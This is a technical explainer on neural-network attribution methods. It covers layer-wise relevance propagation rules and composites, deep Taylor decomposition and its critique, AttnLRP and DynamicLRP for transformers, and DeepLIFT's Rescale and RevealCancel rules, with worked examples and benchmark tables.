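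Recurrent networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), which process a text word by word, multiply activations together. One factor is a signal, and the other is a gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal gets through. Samek and colleagues compare three rules for dividing the relevance of such a product. If the gate is 0.5, the signal is 2 and the relevance is 1, the first rule gives all the relevance to the signal, the second gives 0.8 to the signal and 0.2 to the gate, in proportion to their values, and the third gives 0.5 to each. They report that the first rule, signal-takes-all, clearly did best in simulations and on language data with standard LSTMs, although other rules can do better on customised designs. The gate still matters under this rule because it affects how much relevance the product receives.

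Samek and colleagues also used this rule on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. For questions about whether two objects have the same shape, "shape" was among the three highest-scoring words 5,534 times with LRP and 3,001 times with occlusion. With gradient times input, the top words were mostly ones such as "thing" and "the". This makes the LRP maps more plausible, but it is weaker evidence that they are faithful, because nobody had established how much the network depended on each word.

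### Why deep networks need several rules

Early studies applied one rule to the whole network, which works for shallow networks but causes problems in deep ones. LRP-0 follows the network's gradient closely, and in a deep ReLU network the gradient changes erratically between very similar inputs, an effect called gradient shattering. The resulting heatmap is a scatter of positive and negative pixels with little visible structure. LRP-ε with a small ε gives much the same result.

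Using α = 1 and β = 0 in every layer gives smooth heatmaps that hardly depend on the class. Suppose a network detects fur and stripes. Fur adds 4 to both the cat and dog logits, while stripes add 2 to the cat logit and subtract 1 from the dog logit. LRP-0 assigns stripes a relevance of 2 for the cat and −1 for the dog. With α = 1 and β = 0, the dog's explanation includes only fur and omits the stripes, which distinguish the two classes. When every layer discards negative contributions, relevance tends to flow to whatever strongly activated the network, regardless of the class being explained.

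Kohlbrenner and colleagues show both effects in a photograph of a cat and a dog. They computed heatmaps for the classes "Tiger Cat" and "Bernese Mountain Dog" with the VGG-16 network. When they used either LRP-0 or α = 1 in every layer, the heatmaps for the two classes highlighted largely the same areas. The two Guided Backpropagation heatmaps also largely overlapped. The LRP-0 heatmaps were noisy as well.

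The usual remedy is a composite, which applies different rules at different depths. Near the output, where the class matters most, LRP-0 or LRP-ε keeps positive and negative evidence apart. In lower layers, where a single pixel's effect is hard to separate from its neighbours', LRP-γ or LRP-αβ gives a more stable result. The input layer gets a rule suited to its values. Deep Taylor decomposition provides a theoretical justification for most of these choices.

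| Source | Fully connected layers | Convolutional layers | Input layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montavon, for VGG-16 | LRP-0 | LRP-ε in the upper ones, LRP-γ with γ = 0.25 in the lower ones | zB |
| Kohlbrenner and colleagues | LRP-ε with a small ε, or LRP-0 | LRP-αβ, with α = 1 or 2 | often the flat rule, sometimes zB |

The flat rule splits a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, regardless of what each contributed. The resulting heatmap is less detailed by design. In the cat and dog photograph, a composite without the flat rule highlighted the cat's fur pattern. With the flat rule in all the convolutional layers, the heatmap marked only the general area of the cat.

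These composites suit image classifiers, but other networks may need different rules. Samek and colleagues mention that LRP-ε works well on a convolutional network for text. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest first trying α = 1, β = 0 in every hidden layer, because it has no parameters to tune. However, this is close to the uniform setting that Kohlbrenner and colleagues found insensitive to the class, so it is safer to explain two classes for the same input before relying on it. If the heatmaps are nearly identical, they can't show why the network preferred one class to the other.

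### What composites gain on ImageNet and Pascal VOC

Until 2019, researchers justified composites by how the heatmaps looked. Kohlbrenner and colleagues then tested composites on two image collections in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. They used VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, and a smaller network, CaffeNet, on about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC 2007. The Pascal images often contain several kinds of object, and the researchers computed a separate explanation for each kind, about 15,000 in total.

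Their measure μ is the fraction of positive relevance that falls inside the box. A large object makes a high μ easy to reach, so they also computed μw, which multiplies μ by the ratio of image area to box area. A heatmap that spreads its relevance evenly has a μw of 1. For a box that fills 40% of the image, a μ of 0.7 gives a μw of 1.75.

The test assumes that the networks use the objects to classify images. To check this, Kohlbrenner and colleagues covered either the object or the background with the average colour. Covering the object lowered the logit of the correct class more, especially relative to the area covered. This supports the assumption on average, but if a network recognises a boat partly by the water, an accurate heatmap should show some relevance outside the box, and the test would give it a lower score for doing so.

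Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that composites locate objects better than uniform rules and distinguish better between classes. On ImageNet the advantage depends heavily on the settings:

| Setting on ImageNet | μ | μw |
|---|---|---|
| α = 2 in every layer | 0.706 | 1.702 |
| Composites with α = 1 | 0.690 | 1.704 |

The composites with α = 1 were slightly worse on μ and practically equal on μw. One likely reason is that each ImageNet image has only one labelled class, so a heatmap that highlights the most prominent object regardless of class will usually fall inside the box. Pascal VOC is a harder test because a map for the cat class scores lower if it highlights the dog. The cat and dog maps are therefore a stronger argument for composites, since they show that composites respond to the class. Both measures also exclude negative relevance, so they can't show whether a rule handles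 evidence against a class correctly.

### Batch normalisation and software

Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract a stored mean m from each value, divide by a stored standard deviation s, multiply by a learned factor g and add a learned shift t. After training, all four numbers are fixed, so the layer is just another linear step. The usual practice, according to Samek and colleagues, is to fold it into the neighbouring layer before running LRP. If the normalisation follows a layer with weight w and bias b, the combined layer has

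w′ = g·w/s and b′ = g·(b − m)/s + t.

Folding the normalisation into the preceding layer keeps the network's outputs the same and leaves only ordinary layers for LRP to handle. If the normalisation comes after the ReLU, one has to fold it into the next layer instead. This isn't exact at the edges of the image if that layer uses zero padding, because the padding zeros never went through the normalisation.

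*The LRP Toolbox for Artificial Neural Networks* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016) describes one of the first public software packages for LRP. Kohlbrenner and colleagues used this toolbox for CaffeNet and the iNNvestigate package for VGG-16. Zennit, a package for PyTorch, provides ready-made combinations of rules called composites. Its tutorial for version 0.5.1, *Image Classification with VGG and ResNet*, demonstrates two of them. EpsilonPlusFlat combines LRP-ε, the α = 1, β = 0 rule and the flat rule, while EpsilonGammaBox combines LRP-ε, LRP-γ and zB. EpsilonGammaBox needs the lowest and highest pixel values after normalisation, which differ for each colour channel.

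Zennit does the folding with components called canonizers, which the user has to choose to match the network. According to the tutorial, VGG with batch normalisation needs one for LRP to work properly. The tutorial also shows how to skip the folding and pass relevance through these layers unchanged. Both methods run without an error message, so readers can only tell which one produced a heatmap from the code or the methods section of a paper.

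### Checking a run

The first thing to check is which network and output the program explained. Zennit's tutorial loads a network with random weights unless the user changes a setting. In the printed run, this network misclassifies a photograph of a lighthouse, but LRP still produces a heatmap. The tutorial also starts the backward pass from 1 for the lighthouse class instead of from its logit, so the relevance should add up to 1 before any losses. Comparing the total with the logit requires starting from the logit.

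The next check is to add up the relevance in every layer. With LRP-0, the sum over the neurons plus the relevance absorbed by the biases should equal the starting value, apart from rounding. A sudden jump points to the faulty layer. For example, a residual network has connections that skip a block of layers and rejoin the main path later, and a program that sends the full relevance down both paths doubles the total. LRP-ε loses relevance by design, as in the minimum network, where the sum falls from 2 to 1.33 and then to 1.17. Repeating the run with a tiny ε shows whether ε accounts for the whole loss.

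The relevance assigned to biases needs checking layer by layer, because the shares can cancel. In the saturated network at (0.25, 0.25), the output is 0.5 and LRP-0 gives each input 0.25, so the input scores sum to the output even though the output neuron's bias has received 1 and the hidden neuron's bias −1. At (1, 1), the hidden neuron's bias receives nothing and the output neuron's bias receives the whole output. If the biases take much of the relevance at some layer, a report should give that share alongside the heatmap, since the pixel scores can then sum to less or more than the logit.

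Finally, the signs depend on the starting value. Suppose fur contributes 1 to a class and stripes contribute −3, so the logit is −2. LRP-0 assigns them 1 and −3. With α = 1 and β = 0, fur gets the entire −2 and stripes get 0, so the only evidence for the class appears as evidence against it. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that a negative logit can reverse every sign in the map this way. When the logit is positive, the same setting produces no negative scores in the layers that use it, so there may be evidence against the class even if the heatmap shows no blue.

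A heatmap can hide the sign or size of correctly calculated scores. For some of their heatmaps, Samek and colleagues took absolute values and blurred the result. Bach and colleagues divided each map by its largest absolute score, which makes the map for a barely activated class look as vivid as one for a confident prediction. They found that using one scale for a whole set of images preserves the differences in strength.

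## Justifying the LRP rules and extending them to transformers

Conservation doesn't determine the propagation rule, so preferring one rule over another needs some other justification. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) derives several LRP rules from a Taylor expansion of a neuron's relevance. The rules differ only in the point around which the method expands that relevance.

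### A Taylor expansion for each neuron

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point x̃ by a linear one:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ (slope of f with respect to xi at x̃) · (xi − x̃i).

If f(x̃) = 0, x̃ is called a root point. The first term then disappears, leaving a sum with one term per input, and we can read each term as that input's share. In an example from Montavon and colleagues, a network detects buildings, and a good root point would be the input photograph with the building blurred. Only the building differs between the two images, so the trees and sky get no relevance.

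Finding such a point for a whole network means searching for the nearest input with an output of zero, which is slow and may fail. The expansion also leaves out terms that involve several pixels at once, so the shares may not add up to the output. Montavon and colleagues therefore expand one neuron at a time. They treat a neuron's relevance as a function of the layer below, find a root point of that much simpler function, and pass the first-order terms down as relevance.

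Their basic case is a layer of ReLU neurons, xj = max(0, Σ xi·wij + bj), followed by an output that adds up the xj. The output's relevance is its own value. Since no xj can be negative, the sum is zero only where every xj is zero. Expanding around that point gives each neuron a relevance equal to its activation, so

Rj = max(0, Σ xi·wij + bj).

To find a root point of Rj, start at the input x and move against some direction v until the neuron reaches zero. The root point is then x̃ = x − t·v. Along this line Rj falls by Σ vi·wij for each unit of t, so it reaches zero at t = Rj / Σ vi·wij. Input i has moved by t·vi and the slope is wij, which makes its share

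wij · t · vi = (vi·wij / Σ vi·wij) · Rj.

The fractions add up to 1 for any usable direction, so conservation holds whatever v is.

The z-plus rule follows from a choice of v that suits inputs from an earlier ReLU layer. These inputs can't be negative, so the root point shouldn't have negative values either. One way to ensure this is to lower only the inputs with positive weights, each in proportion to its value, and leave the others alone. That means vi = xi where wij is positive and vi = 0 elsewhere. If all the inputs with positive weights fell to zero, only negative contributions and the bias would remain. With a bias of zero or less, the neuron would be off by then, so there must be a root point somewhere along the way. Inserting this v and adding up over the neurons j gives

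Ri = Σ (xi·wij⁺ / Σ xi·wij⁺) · Rj,

where the inner sum runs over all the inputs to neuron j. This is the LRP-αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0.

Other directions lead to other rules. One example is the hidden neuron h2 = max(0, i1 − i2) of the minimum network. At (3, 2) its value is 1, and its root points lie on the line i1 = i2. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) gives the direction for LRP-γ, a later rule.

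| Rule | How the inputs move | Root point | Shares of i1 and i2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | all toward zero, in proportion to their values | (0, 0) | 3 and −2 |
| w² | by the shortest route, in proportion to the weights | (2.5, 2.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| z-plus | only those with positive weights, toward zero | (2, 2) | 1 and 0 |
| zB, bounds 0 and 5 | toward the lower bound for positive weights, the upper bound for negative ones | (2.5, 2.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 |
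| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | toward zero, those with positive weights twice as fast relative to their values | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 and −0.5 |

The w² and zB rules agree here only because their directions happen to coincide.

### What the derivation assumes

Montavon and colleagues call a heatmap consistent if its scores sum to the network's output and none are negative. The second condition assumes that the network has no evidence against the class. The w², z-plus and zB rules all meet this definition, while LRP-0 and LRP-γ can break it. But i2 lowers h2, and of the rules in the table, only LRP-0 and LRP-γ give scores that reflect this.

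The derivation also requires ReLU neurons with biases of zero or less. The threshold unit meets this condition. At x = 11, the root point for z-plus is x = 10, so x receives 11 − 10 = 1, the whole output. Both biases in the saturated network are +1, so the derivation doesn't cover it. For image classifiers, Montavon and colleagues treated each positive bias as an extra neuron that could receive relevance.

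The derivation needs a further assumption for deeper networks, because a neuron's relevance several layers below the output no longer equals its activation. If the layer above uses z-plus, the relevance is the activation xk multiplied by a factor that depends on the weights and relevance above. This factor also depends on xk and the neighbouring activations, but Montavon and colleagues argue that this dependence is weak and treat the factor as constant. The relevance is then a rescaled ReLU neuron, so the one-layer derivation applies again.

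This argument justifies z-plus in every layer except the first, which can use w² or zB. It doesn't justify the composites that later became standard, which use LRP-0 near the output. Montavon and colleagues also tried training a small model to predict each neuron's relevance from the layer below. This gave heatmaps of similar quality on handwritten digits but required extra training.

Their experiments mainly confirm the algebra. They trained a network to output 100 if a picture contained a digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting higher digit, and 0 otherwise. The deep Taylor rules conserved the output and produced no negative scores, whereas a Taylor expansion of the whole network lost much of the relevance. A rule that gave all the relevance to the first pixel would also have both properties, but it would misrepresent the network.

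In a comparison, deep Taylor heatmaps depended less on the network than those from the original LRP rules. For example, LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet but produced maps that were too sparse on GoogleNet. However, the LRP heatmaps were sharper and put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues left explaining this to future work.

### Too much freedom in the root points

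Later reviews cited deep Taylor decomposition as a reason to trust LRP. Sixt and Landgraf dispute that justification with four propositions about applying a Taylor expansion layer by layer.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Within each piece, or linear region, the gradient is constant and a first-order expansion is exact, but outside it the error can be large. The first proposition is that a valid root point for the relevance at some layer must lie in the same linear region as the actual activations, where the regions are those of the network from that layer to the explained logit. Working layer by layer therefore doesn't enlarge the area to search for a root point.

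The threshold unit has a slope of 0 at x = 0, so an expansion around the origin gives x no credit. The origin still seems to be a root point, because a bias of zero or less guarantees that the output there is 0. The z-plus root point, x = 10, lies exactly on the edge of the region and works only with the slope from the active side.

Sixt and Landgraf also computed the root points that the usual rules imply in a small, random three-layer network. On 1,000 inputs, every rule they tried produced some root points where the gradient differed from the gradient at the input, so those points lie in a different region from the input. At some root points, the network's output was the same as at the input. The experiment disproves a general guarantee, but because the network was untrained, it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in trained networks.

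According to the second proposition, if the root points stay fixed while the input varies slightly, the whole recursion reduces to

R(x) = R(x̃) + gradient of f at x · (x − x̃),

with the product taken feature by feature. If the root point is zero and has no relevance of its own, this is gradient times input, the noisy method that deep Taylor decomposition was meant to improve on.

The third proposition covers root points that move with the input. The relevance passed down then depends on how fast they move, which the theory does not specify. Suppose a hidden neuron h has the value 2 and feeds the output with a weight of 1, and the user chooses 1 as its root point. Its relevance is 2 − 1 = 1. If the root point is always 1, the relevance is h − 1, which rises with h, so the next expansion passes some of it to the inputs. If the root point is h − 1, it is still 1 when h = 2, but the relevance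 is 1 for every h. The slope in the next expansion is then zero, so the inputs receive no relevance.

Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory could justify any explanation. This is their interpretation of a proposition that only gives a formula for the effect of moving root points. A weaker version of their conclusion is easy to confirm with h2. A root point at (r, r) gives i1 a share of 3 − r and i2 a share of r − 2. These shares always add up to 1, and a suitable r produces any such split.

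The fourth proposition concerns smooth activation functions, which would remove the restriction to one linear region. But each expansion would then add a higher-order derivative, and nobody knows how a long chain of these derivatives behaves.

The objection shows that deriving a rule from a root point is poor evidence for the rule, since the same theory would have supported a different split. The rules used in practice are fixed formulas that don't exploit this freedom, so the objection doesn't prove any particular heatmap wrong.

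LRP's defenders have mostly relied on practical arguments. The 2019 overview of LRP, which Sixt and Landgraf quote, advises users to inspect the network's layers and ask people which kind of explanation they understand best. This helps make explanations plausible, but not faithful. Kohlbrenner and colleagues' finding that composites respond to the class is a better argument. Sixt and Landgraf accept it for the image networks in question, but add that the convolutional layers of these composites still use z-plus and keep its weaknesses.

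They also discuss a benchmark by Arras, Osman and Samek, in which applying the α = 1, β = 0 rule uniformly produced heatmaps that matched the objects the questions were about. Arras and colleagues suggested that the rule's heatmaps might become insensitive to the output mainly in very deep networks. When Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment, the heatmaps changed with the question but hardly differed between a right and a wrong answer.

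### Why transformers need new rules

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain operations that the original LRP rules don't cover. A transformer represents a text as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of numbers. Its attention layers pass information between tokens. From each token's vector, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value by ordinary linear steps. It then compares each query with all the keys to get scores, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and adds up the values using these weights:

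A = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d) and O = A·V,

where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key.

LRP's basic rules apply to neurons with fixed weights. In attention, the network computes both factors of each product from the input, so relevance could reasonably go to both. In the softmax, raising one token's score lowers the weights of all the others. Layer normalisation divides each vector by a measure of its own size. This divisor changes with the input, so one can't fold it into a neighbouring layer, as one can with the stored numbers in batch normalisation.

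Early attempts to extend LRP to transformers reused the standard rules. According to Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, this caused numerical instability in the softmax and broke conservation in the matrix products. A 2022 method now known as CP-LRP avoided these problems by treating the attention weights as constants, so that relevance flows only through the values. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations applied LRP rules inside the attention blocks but not in the feed-forward blocks between them.

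### The AttnLRP rules

AttnLRP starts from a Taylor expansion of each operation. If Jji is the slope of output j with respect to input i, then

Ri = Σ xi·Jji·Rj / (fj(x) + ε),

with the sign of ε matching that of fj(x). In a linear layer the slope is the weight, so this is LRP-ε. In a footnote, Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion is equivalent to gradient times input when the reference point is the input itself. AttnLRP differs from gradient times input in how it treats the nonlinear operations.

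As in the original LRP, activation functions such as the ReLU pass relevance through unchanged. For linear layers, Achtibat and colleagues use LRP-ε in language models. In vision transformers, they use LRP-γ because the heatmaps are otherwise noisy.

In a product, each factor gets half the relevance. Gradient times input would give the full value a·b to each of a and b, doubling the total. Shapley values with a reference of zero also split the product equally, because whichever factor is added second gets the full value.

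For the softmax, the relevance of score xi is

Ri = xi · (R′i − si · ΣR′j),

where si is the resulting attention weight and R′i is that weight's relevance. This rule doesn't conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend the loss by pointing out that a softmax returns equal weights even when every score is zero. Part of its output therefore belongs to no input, and they treat that part as a hidden bias.

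A small example combines these rules. Suppose a token attends to two tokens with scores of 1.099 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the tokens' values are 4 and −4, they contribute 3 and −1 to the output, for a total of 2. With the relevance set to 2 and ε negligible, the result is:

| Quantity | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the output | 3 | −1 | 2 |
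| AttnLRP: relevance of the values | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| AttnLRP: relevance of the attention weights | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| AttnLRP: relevance of the scores | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| CP-LRP: relevance of the values | 3 | −1 | 2 |

The first score gets 1.099 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1) = 0.82, and the hidden bias absorbs the remaining 0.18. Since each score is a product of a query and a key, the query and key receive 0.41 each. CP-LRP resembles the signal-takes-all rule for recurrent networks, with the attention weight acting as the gate. It does not explain why the token attended mostly to the first token, whereas AttnLRP assigns some relevance to the query and key that produced the high score.

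A plain gradient isn't enough for normalisation. RMSNorm, a common form, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so doubling the vector leaves the output unchanged. The gradient times the input therefore adds up to zero, and an expansion around the actual input would lose all the relevance. Treating the divisor as a constant avoids this, because each output then depends on only one input and passes all its relevance to that input.

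### How AttnLRP performed

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B, Flan-T5 and vision transformers. They reported more faithful explanations than competing methods, including perturbation methods, with about as much computation as one backward pass. AttnLRP also scores the neurons inside the network. For the prompt "Ice bears live in the", the model's next word was "Arctic". The researchers could change the answer to "Desert" or "Candy Store" by turning off the neuron that AttnLRP had linked to "Arctic" and activating other neurons. This kind of intervention is better evidence than a convincing heatmap, though a single prompt shows only that the method can find influential neurons.

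*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) questions both the product rule and the softmax rule. If 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 is split equally at each multiplication, the shares depend on the order of multiplication. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 gets 12 instead. The same effect appeared in two simplified attention networks that computed identical functions but multiplied their matrices in different orders. Their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

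To examine the softmax rule, You and colleagues compared attributions with leave-one-out scores, which are computed by masking one token at a time, a form of occlusion. They used BERT, a 12-layer language model, on two collections of film reviews, SST (short texts) and IMDB (longer ones). The last two columns come from a removal test in which higher numbers are better.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal test, SST | Removal test, IMDB |
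|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

Skipping the softmax, as CP-LRP does, brought the scores much closer to leave-one-out on SST, with most of the improvement coming from the middle and later layers. You et al. suggest that the local slope is a poor guide when the scores are large but similar, because small changes reveal little about the effect of removing a token.

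This is weaker evidence against AttnLRP than the correlations suggest, because leave-one-out is also flawed. In the saturated network, for example, it gives both inputs zero. In the removal test, AttnLRP does better on SST and CP-LRP on IMDB. It therefore makes sense to run both on a new model, especially since CP-LRP only requires treating the attention weights as constants.

### Rules for operations instead of layers

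Each new type of layer requires a new LRP rule and new code. The AttnLRP software supports several model families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and BERT, but it needs a modified copy of each model. Lee and Millan Arias (2025) introduced DynamicLRP in *Always Keep Your Promises* to avoid this. It defines rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Libraries like PyTorch record these operations in a computation graph to calculate gradients, and DynamicLRP follows this graph backward, applying a relevance rule at each operation.

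The graph stores only the values required to compute the gradient. The slope of a + b is 1 for both inputs, so PyTorch doesn't keep a and b, but LRP requires their values to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP therefore creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds operations that did store usable values. It recomputes a and b from those values, then sends the delayed relevance down the path it has already covered. Residual connections can create a circular wait, in which completing a promise requires a value from a part of the graph that the program can't enter until the promise is complete. The program then searches ahead, out of the normal order. The running time still grows no faster than that of an ordinary backward pass, although storing the promises takes extra memory.

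The choice of rule also matters at this level. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing the relevance among the terms in proportion to their absolute values. This avoids the very large scores that can arise when terms nearly cancel, but a negative term then appears to support a sum that it lowers, as h2 would in the minimum network.

Lee and Millan Arias checked 15 models for text, images and audio, including Mamba, which isn't a transformer. They report rules for 31,440 of 31,465 operations in the models' graphs, or 99.92%. The counts for the individual models add up to 30,840 of 30,865, but the percentage is the same. Of the 25 operations without a rule, 24 were in Mamba. This coverage makes LRP much easier to apply to new architectures, but having a rule for each operation doesn't guarantee that the resulting heatmap is faithful. Lee and Millan Arias call the method model-agnostic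 in the looser sense that it works on any architecture.

They compared faithfulness by blurring parts of images, starting with the most relevant parts in one run and the least relevant in another. The score is the area between the two output curves, so a higher score is better.

| Network and method | Score | Runs per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, AttnLRP | 1.46 | 6.02 | 0.96 GB |
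| Vision transformer, DynamicLRP | 1.46 | 9.74 | 1.6 GB |
| VGG-16, Zennit | 1.69 | 29.41 | 1.4 GB |
| VGG-16, DynamicLRP | 1.77 | 21.79 | 2.3 GB |

The tie on the vision transformer is unsurprising because Lee and Millan Arias tuned DynamicLRP to behave like AttnLRP. In this experiment they also skipped the softmax and sent relevance only through the final matrix product of each attention layer. The result shows that general-purpose code can match specialised code, but it doesn't test a new set of rules.

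They also tested two language models on questions whose answers appear in a given passage. The highest-scoring token was inside the model's own answer 97.5% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. A faithful explanation would probably highlight the answer, but the model also has to use the question to find it, and this measure does not count how much relevance the question receives.

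### Transformer attribution in 2026

Work in 2026 extended attribution beyond input tokens. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) proposes a propagation method that attributes predictions to a model's components. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP to transformers that forecast time series. The paper multiplies each input by a modified gradient, computed in one backward pass, and averages the absolute scores over many examples to get a global score for each input variable.

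The global score is a proxy for the average squared gradient, which measures how sensitive the forecast is to a variable. But relevance also depends on the size of the input. A variable with values around 10 and a slope of 0.1 gets about the same relevance as one with values around 1 and a slope of 1, although the forecast is ten times as sensitive to the second. Anyone using AttnLRP this way should first put the variables on a common scale.

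## Computing DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT passes credit backward through a network layer by layer, as LRP does, but it divides the change in the output from its value on a reference input instead of the output itself. Shrikumar and colleagues run the network once on the input and once on the reference, and record how much each neuron's value changes. A single backward pass then divides the change in the output among the input features.

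### Multipliers and the chain rule

Let t be the neuron to explain, usually a logit, and t⁰ its value at the reference input. Its difference from reference is Δt = t − t⁰. Suppose the neurons x1, …, xn in an earlier layer completely determine t. DeepLIFT gives each of them a contribution C(xi, t), and these must satisfy

C(x1, t) + C(x2, t) + … + C(xn, t) = Δt.

Shrikumar and colleagues call this requirement summation-to-delta. For the input features it is the same as completeness, but it also applies to each hidden layer. The user chooses only the reference input, because running the network on it gives the reference values of all hidden neurons.

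The backward pass works with multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the neuron's own difference, m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx. A derivative is the same kind of ratio for an infinitely small change, whereas a multiplier covers the whole distance between the reference and the input. Multipliers follow a chain rule like the one for derivatives:

m(xi, t) = Σ m(xi, yj) · m(yj, t),

where the sum runs over the neurons yj in the layer between xi and t. To see that this preserves the total, multiply both sides by Δxi and add up over i. For each yj, the terms Δxi · m(xi, yj) add up to Δyj, so the right-hand side becomes Σ Δyj · m(yj, t), which is Δt. DeepLIFT therefore needs only a rule for each type of layer.

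### The Linear and Rescale rules

The Linear rule covers fully connected and convolutional layers before their activation functions. If z = b + Σ wi·xi, then Δz = Σ wi·Δxi, so the contribution of xi is wi·Δxi and its multiplier is the weight wi. The bias b is the same in both runs, so it cancels in Δz. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) proved this for an early version of the method in *Not Just A Black Box*. Biases therefore never receive credit in DeepLIFT, unlike in LRP-0, where the bias of the threshold unit got −10. They still influence the result, because they determine where each neuron starts and ends on its activation function.

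The Rescale rule covers activation functions. A ReLU or sigmoid y = f(z) has only one input, so summation-to-delta requires that z gets the entire change in y:

m(z, y) = Δy / Δz.

In the threshold unit at x = 11, z rises from −10 to 1 and y rises from 0 to 1. The multiplier is therefore 1/11, and the contribution of x is 11 × 1/11 = 1. At x = 10.01, DeepLIFT gives x a contribution of 0.01, whereas gradient times input jumps to 10.01.

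In the saturated network, going from the reference to (1, 1) changes the sum entering the ReLU from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore −1/−2 = 0.5. Multiplying it by the weights on either side, which are both −1, gives 0.5 for each input, so the attribution is (0.5, 0.5). The ReLU is off at (1, 1) and its gradient is 0, but DeepLIFT still assigns credit to the inputs through it because it was on at the reference.

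The table shows the calculation for the minimum network at (3, 2), starting from the output in the bottom row.

| Quantity | At the reference | At the input | Difference | Multiplier to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| i2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | (−1) × (−1) = 1 |
| Sum entering h1, i1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Sum entering h2, i1 − i2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| h1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| h2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
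| o | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Multiplying each input's difference by its multiplier gives a contribution of 0 for i1 and 2 for i2. Shrikumar and colleagues object that i2 gets credit for lowering h2, when it could do so only because i1 had raised h2. If i1 were 0, h2 would be 0 regardless of i2.

### RevealCancel

The RevealCancel rule examines what the positive and negative contributions to a neuron would do without each other. Let Δz⁺ be the sum of all the positive terms wi·Δxi and Δz⁻ the sum of all the negative ones. The rule then divides the change in y = f(z) into two parts:

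Δy⁺ = ½ [f(z⁰ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰)] + ½ [f(z⁰ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½ [f(z⁰ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰)] + ½ [f(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁺)].

Each line averages the effect of adding one part first and the effect of adding it second. The positive and negative inputs then have separate multipliers, Δy⁺/Δz⁺ and Δy⁻/Δz⁻. For h2 in the minimum network, z⁰ is 0, Δz⁺ is 3 and Δz⁻ is −2.

| Order | Effect of the positive part on h2 | Effect of the negative part on h2 |
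|---|---|---|
| Positive part first | from 0 to 3: +3 | from 3 to 1: −2 |
| Negative part first | from 0 to 1: +1 | stays at 0: 0 |
| Average | +2 | −1 |

So i1 contributes 2 to h2 and i2 contributes −1. The output is i1 − h2, so i1 contributes 3 − 2 = 1 to it and i2 contributes 0 − (−1) = 1. These contributions equal the Shapley values. For any two positive inputs, RevealCancel gives each input half the smaller value.

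The averages are the Shapley values of a game with two players, the positive part and the negative part. With only two players, the rule evaluates f at four points however many inputs the neuron has, so the calculation is fast. In the saturated network and the threshold unit, all the contributions to the ReLU have the same sign, so RevealCancel gives the same results as Rescale.

Later layers have to keep the two parts of each neuron's change separate. The Linear rule assigns both parts of Δxi to Δz⁺ if wi·Δxi is positive, and to Δz⁻ if it is negative. If the two parts cancel, so that Δxi is 0, the rule assigns half of each part to Δz⁺ and half to Δz⁻. A multiplier of 0 would also satisfy summation-to-delta but would discard both parts.

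Shrikumar and colleagues still prefer Rescale for neurons whose inputs are only noise below a certain threshold. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, x1 − x2 − 10) and the input is (12, 5). Its output is 0 at both the input and the zero reference, so Rescale assigns nothing to x1 or x2. RevealCancel averages each input's effect over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. Adding x1 first raises the output to 2, and adding x2 then returns it to 0. Adding x2 first keeps the output at 0 throughout. RevealCancel therefore assigns 1 to x1 and −1 to x2, although the neuron's final output is still 0. These scores are informative if x2 represents a real inhibitor, but they add noise to the heatmap if both inputs are random fluctuations.

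### Neurons that barely change

The ratio Δy/Δz becomes unreliable when Δz is close to zero, because rounding errors can dominate both differences. As z approaches its reference value, the ratio approaches the activation function's derivative there, if that derivative exists. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore use the gradient instead of the ratio when Δz is small.

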